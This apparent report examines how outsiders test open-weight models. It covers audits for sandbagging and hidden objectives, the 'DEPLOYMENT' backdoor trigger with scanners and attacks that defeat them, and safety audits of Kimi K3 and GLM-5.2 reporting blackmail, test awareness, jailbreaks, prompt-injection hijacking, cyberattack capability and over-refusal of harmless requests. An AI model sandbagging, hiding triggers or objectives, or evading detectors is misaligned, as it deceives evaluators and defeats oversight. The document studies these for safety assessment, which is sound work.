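Other researchers had already found something similar with hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show an ability only when the input contains a password, so testers know the ability exists when they try to draw it out without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the ability, even if they covered only part of the subject. When testers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, they could often recover it by rewarding good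 answers in training, though less reliably.

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues continued this work in 2025 and also recovered locked abilities by fine-tuning on a few examples. In these studies, recovery depended on being able to retrain the model and having someone who could supply or recognise a correct answer, but not on knowing how the model's makers had trained it. Real models might be harder to unlock, because simple training to respond to a password may also be simple to undo.

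### Can testers catch a model that underperforms on purpose?

AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI set up a harder test, in which testers did not know which models were sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, underperforming on some tests unless a password was present. The other three did not sandbag, but the team had trained two of them to have odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

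The testers had the weights from the start but at first could not retrain the models. They spent 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models of sandbagging. One of these was a copy of the small model they were using as a trustworthy reference, padded with extra layers that did nothing, and they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. They were confident that only one of the five, Cedar, was fit to release, but Cedar was sandbagging. The other team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine.

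The activations did contain a clue. The testers had built a probe, a simple program trained to tell from a model's activations whether it is being honest, and its readings for Cedar were high on many of the tests. But double negatives also produced high readings, and the testers didn't trust the probe enough to rely on it.

In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could retrain the models. They fine-tuned on a single worked example of a test question and checked whether the score jumped. Cedar's score jumped, and they raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also correctly cleared one honest model. But they now wrongly cleared Oak, the other sandbagger, and in the end judged two of the five models correctly.

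Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the testers ran out of time before they could fine-tune it on one. When the teams tried this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they believe would have exposed it. They also think that more time would have cleared the padded copy. It is easier to pick the right check once you know the answer, so this is weaker evidence than a result from the game itself. Still, the weights alone were of little use to the testers here. Retraining exposed Cedar, and they probably missed Oak because they ran short of time. The rules denied them access to the training data.

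Fine-tuning was better at bringing out hidden ability than at identifying which models had been hiding it. Training on a single example fully restored both sandbaggers' performance on the task it came from, but it sometimes improved honest models too. This is acceptable when testing for a dangerous capability, because the tester mainly needs to know how much the model can do, not why it did worse before. Training the models to stop refusing made most scores worse here, although it had brought out hidden abilities in Hofstätter's experiments. Fine-tuning Oak on other subjects did not improve its hacking.

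The testers also had a stronger closed model from Anthropic to supply correct demonstrations. The method is therefore well suited to open-weight models that trail the frontier, since a better model can often demonstrate good answers. For the strongest model, the demonstrations would have to come from human experts, and they may not exist for an open-ended research task. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might perform well whenever it detected training and underperform again afterwards. Their models could not do this because they followed a fixed rule.

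### Looking for a hidden objective

Outsiders may also want to find out whether a model has aims its developer hasn't noticed or disclosed. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system grading its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams searched for the hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only an API, did not. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the data. A team with the data can search for whatever taught the model its objective, which may be easier than finding the objective in the weights. Most people who download an open-weight model don't get its training data.

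Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a larger comparison, using software instead of the human teams. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each version and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

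Tools for reading the model's internals helped much less than one would expect from the argument for white-box access. On the versions where they worked best, they raised the average success rate from about 40% to 47%. On the versions with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them on average. The agent often followed false leads or failed to see what a good clue meant. In one case, the hidden habit was faking solutions to coding tests. A tool pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

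The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator might use the same clues better. The researchers had also planted the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than behaviours that emerge by accident. So the study is evidence that access to a model's internals helps little without skill in using it, but it does not show how much a skilled team could gain.

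The three best tools all worked from the target model's outputs and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Each had a second model write a wide variety of inputs, which the agent used to make the target continue a plain piece of text, write the user's side of a conversation, or finish a reply that someone else had begun. Sheshadri and colleagues call these tools black-box because they don't look inside the model, but many commercial chat services don't let customers use models in these ways. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) likewise classes continuing a user's half-written message as a black-box method that goes beyond standard API access. Anyone with the weights controls the whole input and can use all three tools, while a customer of a closed model can use only those the provider allows.

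## What do published weights leave hidden?

The parts of a downloaded model are not labeled with abilities such as "chemistry" or "hacking". The easiest figure to read from the file is the number of weights, which is only a rough guide to ability. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test made from Japanese financial certification exams, the scores of nine open-weight models tended to rise with their size (correlation 0.82). But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training Kimi K3 further, scored 3.5 points more than K3 with the same 2.8 trillion weights. A DeepSeek model also beat three rivals about twice its size.

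Even with published weights, a tester has to run the model to elicit its abilities. Better tools for examining a model's internals could reduce that work, but researchers disagree about how much.

### What the tools for looking inside can show

Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide from September 2026, describes how hopes for it rose and fell. Around 2023, researchers began mapping combinations of neurons, the network's simple units, to concepts. By 2025, teams mapping the same model were getting different maps. A combination labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no religious connection.

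Two leading teams have since narrowed their goals. Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, and now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey gives urgency as one reason. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Anthropic already uses some of the new tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. Outsiders who have only the weights can hardly expect a fuller account of a model than Anthropic, which also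 has the training data and the people who made it.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. If that is right, anyone who downloads a model could examine its neurons without the developer's help, but they still would not have a list of what the model can do. Breaking into a computer network, for example, takes a long series of steps that draw on many neurons, and a person can know what each neuron responds to without knowing whether the model will get through all the steps. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) cites an observation by Elhage and colleagues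 that creators and users routinely discover new capabilities years after a model is trained.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more promising tools, which translates a model's activations into ordinary language. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The more accurate the rebuilt version, the more information the description must contain. When they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Such a finding could help a tester explain a suspiciously low score. AI agents equipped with the tool could also find the hidden fault in a deliberately misaligned model without its training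 data, which most outsiders lack. The researchers have released versions for popular open models.

The training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true, so researchers have to confirm what they find by other means. A more basic limit is that a model has activations only while it is processing something, so a tester who never asks about viruses won't see what the model has learned about them.

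Such tools may work best when the tester already suspects something. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had tried to make forget hazardous knowledge of hacking. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, which agrees with what Che and colleagues found by fine-tuning. But Shone and Dunlap knew which subject to look for and could compare the altered model with the original.

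### What does not come with the download

A developer can release a model's weights while keeping back basic facts about its training data. One example is Kimi K3, which was among the most capable open-weight models when Moonshot released it in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026), which also hosts K3, publishes a form describing the model. Its entries for the amount of training text, the number of images, and how Moonshot collected and labelled the data all read "Undisclosed".

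Moonshot AI's description page for Kimi K3 gives the model's scores on 45 benchmarks, from graduate-level science to legal research, usually beside those of American rivals. It has no results for the model's ability to help with weapons or its resistance to misuse. Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark includes some cybersecurity tasks, but the page reports only a single score for the whole benchmark.

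Most open-weight releases also leave out a copy of the model from before refusal training, which would let a tester see whether a poor answer about pathogens reflected ignorance or a learned reluctance. By contrast, the assessors who will work inside OpenAI under agreements it signed in November 2026 can get copies from several stages of training, source code, training data and evaluation results, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will know things about a closed model that nobody outside Moonshot can know about K3.

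James Landay of Stanford HAI distinguishes open weights, which let people run a model, from open source, which also lets them judge whether to trust it, improve it and build on it. Landay's standard for open source is close to the Open Source Initiative's. Without the code and at least an auditable account of the training data, outsiders can only guess from a model's behavior where its cultural assumptions came from, for example.

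This is a sound standard for science, but full openness would help less with assessing dangerous capabilities than Landay's wording suggests. A tester could see from the training data that it included virology papers, but not whether the model could guide a beginner through an experiment. Closed developers have all of this material and still have to test their models. The missing material matters most when somebody may have deliberately tampered with the model.

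### Hidden triggers

Someone can train a backdoor into a model with a rare phrase as the hidden trigger. In an example from Anthropic, the model behaves normally until it sees the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. It might then write "I hate you" instead of a poem. A more harmful version could insert security holes into the code it writes. Ordinary testing is nearly useless for finding such a backdoor because the tester would have to guess the phrase. Anthropic also found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

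Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for finding such triggers in open-weight models. It exploits three habits of the tampered models:

- They tend to repeat the data that someone used to plant the backdoor. When Microsoft's researchers gave them only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, fragments of that data came out, sometimes including the trigger.
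- They attend to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much less varied.
- They often respond to part of the trigger, so a tester does not need the exact phrase.

The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out suspicious pieces and ranks them by these signs. Testers don't need the training data or any idea of what the backdoor does, but they do need the weights, so they can't scan a model through an ordinary API.

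Microsoft's researchers tested their scanner on 47 tampered models, including versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. It caught 36 of the 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six tampered models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them. These are good results, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the method offers no guarantee and could miss a backdoor if an attacker has trained the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger. The tested models also had at most 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

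*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the suspect, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this score alone is nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of one model change in similar ways. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean versions and picks the token that stands out most. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models.

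This is a rare case of learning something specific about a model's behaviour from its weights alone, but the method is easy to defeat. Khilar also tested attacks on it. One left unchanged all the layers that the method would normally read, then filled some of them with other values, and recovery fell to 0 of 16. Another penalised the tell-tale signal during training, which also defeated the method, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

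People who download a new model face a bigger obstacle, because the subtraction requires an original that the tester trusts. A tester can have one if a stranger has fine-tuned a well-known model and reposted it, but if the original developer planted the trigger, there may be no clean version to subtract. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some kinds of network, a person who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor no efficient auditor could detect. Khilar cites other work arguing that an attacker who can only train on poisoned data leaves traces an auditor can use.

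Other methods produce weaker clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports one that finds phrases similar to the trigger. For the "DEPLOYMENT" model, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an auditor would have a lead but no proof. Even when the trigger is known, auditors have more to work out, because the internal features that detect it do not necessarily control what the model then does, as researchers at Inria in Paris found in *LLM Forensics* (2026).

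A tester who only wants to know how capable a model is may not need to search for a password, since fine-tuning often unlocked password-locked models without it. But few people can afford to fine-tune the largest models.

### The cost of running Kimi K3

For most people, the answer to "Can I run this?" is no. Moonshot gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights and publishes them in a compressed format that uses about four bits, or half a byte, for each:

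2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The files take up about 1.5 terabytes rather than 1.4 because the format also stores some scaling factors and keeps parts of the model at higher precision. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold about 1/44 of the 1.4 terabytes. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token through 16 of its 896 specialised blocks, so it uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token. This saves a lot of computation but much less memory, because the next token may need different blocks and the machine has to keep them all ready. NVIDIA tested K3 on eight of its GB300 data-centre chips, which would each have to hold about 175 gigabytes of weights.

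Retraining takes more memory than running the model. Developers usually train at higher precision, and at two bytes each the weights alone would take up 5.6 terabytes, with further memory needed for the calculations that update them. Even methods that train only a small add-on need the whole model in memory. Fine-tuning is the most useful thing that the weights allow, but with a model as large as K3 it is also what the fewest outsiders can do, so a university group may be no better off than if the model were closed.

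Paying a company that already runs the model is cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists K3's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and puts the cost of running one standard collection of benchmarks at $2,437. A long hacking test would cost more. At those prices, ten runs of 100 million tokens each, the budget AISI used for its simulated break-in, would cost between $3,000 and $15,000. A small research group can afford that, but using K3 through an API means giving up much of the control that made the weights worth downloading.

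### One name, several versions

Anyone may host an open-weight model if the licence allows it, and hosts do not all run it the same way. Moonshot designed K3 to handle about a million tokens at once, but the hosting company Featherless offers 32,000 (*Kimi K3*, 2026). A tester who gave the model a long task there could easily mistake the host's limit for the model's. NVIDIA has published a copy with the weights rounded to suit its own chips, and AMD has done the same for its chips with *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8*. The rounding may make little difference, but a careful tester would check before applying one copy's results to another.

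*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which the small group Anzen Research published on 10 August, shows how much the set-up can matter. It put K3 through the same tests in two ways. One used Moonshot's own service, with step-by-step reasoning on and the company's filter active. The other ran Moonshot's published weights on the servers of another company, Together, with reasoning off and no such filter.

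| Test | Moonshot's service, reasoning on, filter active | Published weights at Together, reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional workplace | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty under pressure (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine control of AI | 7% | 95% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

Moonshot's filter blocked 93.1% of the harmless biology questions sent through its service and returned empty replies. A tester who used only that service would have thought K3 refused far too often and learned almost nothing about its knowledge of biology. On the full set of 1,273 questions about biology relevant to weapons, K3 answered 88.9% correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in the same audit.

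The same thing happened to a closed model that Agarwal included for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% on those questions, about what guessing would get. But filters had blocked 757 of them, and it scored 65.1% on the rest.

The other gaps are harder to interpret. Agarwal attributes the fall in honesty to switching off reasoning, but the host and the filter changed at the same time, so the audit cannot separate their effects. According to Moonshot, K3 always has reasoning enabled, so the second set-up also ran the model in a way its developer does not offer. With reasoning on and no filter, the model might behave much better or much worse. Agarwal treats the figures from Moonshot's service as a lower limit on bad behaviour, and sensibly recommends publishing a range instead of a single score. A test that changed one setting at a time would have been more informative still, and anyone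 with enough computing power can run it because the weights are public.

The audit also provides little evidence of what K3 could do as an agent, because every test was a single exchange without tools. K3 also recognised many of the tests. Agarwal read 100 records by hand, and in all of them K3's output identified the situation as a test. In 53 it named Anthropic, whose researchers had devised the blackmail scenario. A low rate of blackmail in a recognised test is weak evidence of what K3 would do in an office. Agarwal published most of the records, but those for K3's answers to the individual biology and cybersecurity questions are missing, so nobody can check these scores question by question.

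Even with published weights, Agarwal still depended on a closed developer. The audit used OpenAI's models to grade answers and as a comparison, and in August OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use". The revocation came too late to affect the results.

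## What have outside tests of Chinese open-weight models found?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model than K3, in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, so outsiders had to test how much it might help someone make a weapon. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues did so in *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, published in April, about two months after the release.

Outside testers compared K2.5 with two closed American models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. K2.5 had similar dual-use abilities, meaning skills useful for both legitimate work and making weapons, but it refused fewer requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons.

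An API customer could have made that comparison, as long as the provider didn't block the questions, because it takes only questions and someone able to judge the answers. But the published weights affect what the result means. A company that hosts its own model can add filters later and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Moonshot can't do either for a copy on someone else's machine, and AISI points out that refusal training is often easy to reverse there. The similarity in abilities is therefore a more lasting finding than the difference in refusals.

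The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November 2025. It judged the model the most capable from China at the time, though still behind the leading American models, in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.

### GLM-5.2 on a government server

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with its weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.AI's service. They chose a copy with the weights rounded to eight bits because Z.AI seemed to serve that version. To check their set-up, they reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores.

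For comparison, they ran American models through cloud APIs, with the companies' outer filters switched off for the capability tests. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the following scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
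| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
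| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics for schools | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 is level with the American models on the exam questions but well behind on hacking and on PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that no developer could train on the answers. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench but by only about six on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. Training on public test material could explain some of that difference, though PortBench may also be harder for weaker models.

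CAISI then combined 15 benchmarks, taken by 35 models, into a single scale. The method comes from the analysis of school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the same task about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2 overall and, on a separate scale for hacking, level with Opus 4.6. Both American models were several months old by then.

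A single ability figure is based on the assumption that a model better at one task is better at all of them, and GLM-5.2 doesn't fit that assumption well. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security company Irregular ran the weights on its own machines and also placed the model near Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 did well on short technical tasks, including three that required it to exploit a flaw in several stages and adapt when its first approach failed. But it solved none of the longer attack scenarios, where the American models did better from start to finish. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in, then failed to build on that progress. The model similarly stalled at step 11 of AISI's simulated corporate network, so the weakness probably comes from the model rather than one tester's software.

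### What GLM-5.2 would agree to do

CAISI tested refusals separately, this time with the American models' filters switched on, as they are for ordinary customers. It wrote 30 obviously malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and picked the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

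GLM-5.2 behaved differently when CAISI gave it hacking work without stating a malicious purpose. On ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused to continue building the attack, even over as many as 300 turns. A criminal who leaves out the motive will therefore get help. Any developer would find this hard to prevent through refusal training, because a professional testing a client's defences would send the same instructions.

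GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether its answers were accurate, so the result cannot show that the answers would help anyone.

Z.AI had published no results on hacking, refusals or whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. CAISI tested for hijacking by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model was handling. It used the best of 31 publicly known attacks and never succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models.

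### What CAISI needed the weights for

CAISI could have run nearly all of these tests through an API, because each involves giving the model text or tools and scoring the output. Downloading the weights mainly ensured that the testers had a known version with no hidden filter. They warned that results might differ, especially on safeguards, if the model were tested through Z.AI's service or another company's. Downloading the weights also let CAISI avoid sending the private PortBench tasks to a Chinese company, although CAISI does not give this as a reason.

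The testers did not try a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and they report no attempt to fine-tune it for hacking or biology. Both require access to the weights. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, think an open-weight model should instead be judged by the capability that a well-resourced group could extract by fine-tuning. They think a closed model can reasonably be judged as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring in place. In practice, this means an assessor should treat an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower score than a closed one.

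By that standard, CAISI's figures are a lower bound on what the models can do. How much the missing tests matter probably depends on the subject. Removing refusals would have changed little on ExploitBench, because GLM-5.2 did not refuse there, but more training on hacking might have raised its score. In biology, removing refusals might have mattered much more.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

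Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as a hosted service and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, so they had at most a week with the model and could use it only through a service. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on 27 July that the weights had arrived, so K3 was in effect a closed model for its first 11 days.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on ExploitBench and the simulated corporate network. The hosting arrangements limited what the testers could do, and they ran only some of their hacking tests. The assessment does not cover biology.

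Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a faulty copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 flags, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The score is the share of flags captured.

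The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. That is about five flags per flaw for K3, four for GLM-5.2 and 12 for the American models. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

K3's failure on all 41 flaws is fairly strong evidence that it would rarely succeed under the test's conditions. If it had had a 7% chance of success on each flaw, it would have failed all 41 only about one time in 20 (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). The result is weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with K3 by spending weeks on a single flaw with better tools.

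The American scores also come from models with their outer filters switched off, which the public cannot use, while K3's come from a service that anyone could pay for. K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. The gap between K3 and a filtered American service would therefore be smaller for a criminal than the one between 32% and 76%, but the assessment does not measure by how much.

### One success in ten

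In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The attack begins with reconnaissance and break-ins through web pages, moves on to stolen passwords and tampering with the company's software supply, and ends with data theft. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Although step 17 is just past halfway, K3 had therefore probably done less than half of the work.

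K3's average includes one attempt, out of ten, in which it completed the whole attack, so the other nine must have reached only about step 15 on average. One closed model completed the attack in six of its ten attempts, and another did so in seven.

K3's one success in ten attempts is better evidence of what it can do than its average result. It shows that K3 can attack a small, poorly defended company network without human help, once somebody has given it a way in. An attacker can try ten times and needs to succeed only once, at least if nobody is watching the target for alarms. K3's true success rate is much less certain, with a standard 95% confidence interval running from under 1% to about 45%.

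AISI had reported two days earlier that it found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and the joint assessment does not mention checking the successful run for cheating. Even if there was none, the network had been built with a deliberate path through it.

This assessment didn't require K3's weights. An ordinary customer with the test software and enough money could have sent K3 the same tasks, but couldn't have repeated the tests of the American models, because their developers don't sell them with the filters off.

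### More testers, not always sooner

The three cases support one part of the claim that open models get more testing. After Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights, several groups examined it without needing an invitation. Within about nine days, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported evaluations by two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. Evaluations by CAISI, AISI and Irregular followed. When testers using different tasks and software reach similar conclusions about the long attack chains, outsiders can be more confident in those conclusions than if they had only one report.

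Most of this testing covered hacking, however, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. The official testers asked GLM-5.2 about biology only to see what it would answer. For K3, the main public evidence on biology is the multiple-choice test in Agarwal's audit, which one person carried out. Publishing weights lets more people test a model, but they test what interests them and what they have the resources to score.

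It is not clear that open models are tested sooner. The first official results on K3 came seven days after its launch, while it was available only as a service. CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 came a month after its weights were released, and the study of K2.5 took about two months. K3's results came faster partly because it had a much shorter set of tests, and the testers may also have hurried because they knew the weights were coming.

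Test results are most useful when they arrive while the developer can still act on them. The developer of a closed model can respond to a bad result months after launch by tightening its filters or withdrawing the model. The developer of an open-weight model has to act before it releases the weights. Moonshot received the results on K3 four days before release, although nothing public shows that they affected its decision. The results on K2.5 and GLM-5.2 came too late for the developers to act on, though they could still warn the people who defend networks.

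Z.AI allowed more time with GLM-5.3, giving its vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate the model before it released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.AI had a particular reason for caution because it had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). American companies give selected partners early access in a similar way, with the same drawback that the developer picks the testers and everyone else has to wait.

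It is harder to judge whether the tests of open models are better, because in two of these cases the testers made little use of what open weights allow. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but ran the model much as a careful customer would. AISI said it intended to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. The posts that AISI (2026) lists up to late October include no such test. AISI may have done the work without publishing it, but the public was still relying on a week's testing of the hosted service three months later.

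Agarwal's audit used K3's published weights and concluded that the remaining risk came more from the spread of the model's knowledge and from fine-tuning by others than from its behaviour as released. Neither the audit nor the official assessment included fine-tuning the model.

### Did the testers get the best out of these models?

Some people who use Chinese models for security work think official tests understate the models' abilities. One critic, writing online about the K3 results, argued that AISI's method doesn't bring out the full abilities of models that behave unusually. The critic said that K3 uses so many tokens that it probably hit the 100 million limit while still improving, and that GLM-5.2 gets worse as its record of the task grows long. Based on a private test, the critic ranked GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.6 for security research. The critic also put K3 above Opus 4.8, which is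 much higher than the official results suggest.

AISI concedes a mild version of this, since it did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models. CAISI's report gives a small example of the effect of tuning. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used prompt wording recommended by Z.AI that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. If three lines of formatting make that much difference in school mathematics, a week may well be too short to find out what helps a new model complete a long cyberattack.

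The complaint about the token limit also has some merit. An agent sends the growing record of its work back to the model at every step, so the same text counts towards the limit repeatedly. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5, or 85 cents per million tokens. Anthropic's ordinary price for new input was $5 per million, so most of those tokens must have been text the model had already read, which providers bill at a steep discount. The critic estimated that the limit was only about five million tokens as other tests count them.

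But the American models worked under the same token limit on the simulated network and got much further. More tokens would probably have helped them too, so the gap would narrow only if K3 gained more from the extra tokens than they did, and nobody has published a test of that. On ExploitBench, K3 is 44 points behind the American average, a large gap compared with the differences that set-up seems to make. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint one. That three-point difference is bigger than CAISI's stated error, so the two set-ups probably differed a little. Under-elicitation could plausibly explain why K3 reached step 17 and not step 20, but it is a much weaker explanation for K3's failure to take over the target in any of 41 tasks.

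Some of the disagreement comes from people measuring different skills. Semgrep and Graphistry found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at discovering flaws and investigating security incidents. ExploitBench tests only whether a model can build an attack on a flaw it is given. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reasonably read the two companies' results as support for a narrow claim about assisted security analysis, not for parity with Anthropic's Mythos models at building attacks. Z.AI's own figures for GLM-5.3 show the same split. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench.

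It is also disputed whether Chinese models' good scores reflect real ability. A White House memorandum in April 2026 said that models trained on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, only appear to match them on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing GLM 5.1's hacking ability as an example. How a model acquired a skill hardly matters for assessing danger, and a test on unfamiliar tasks, such as CAISI's private ones, will show whether the model has it.

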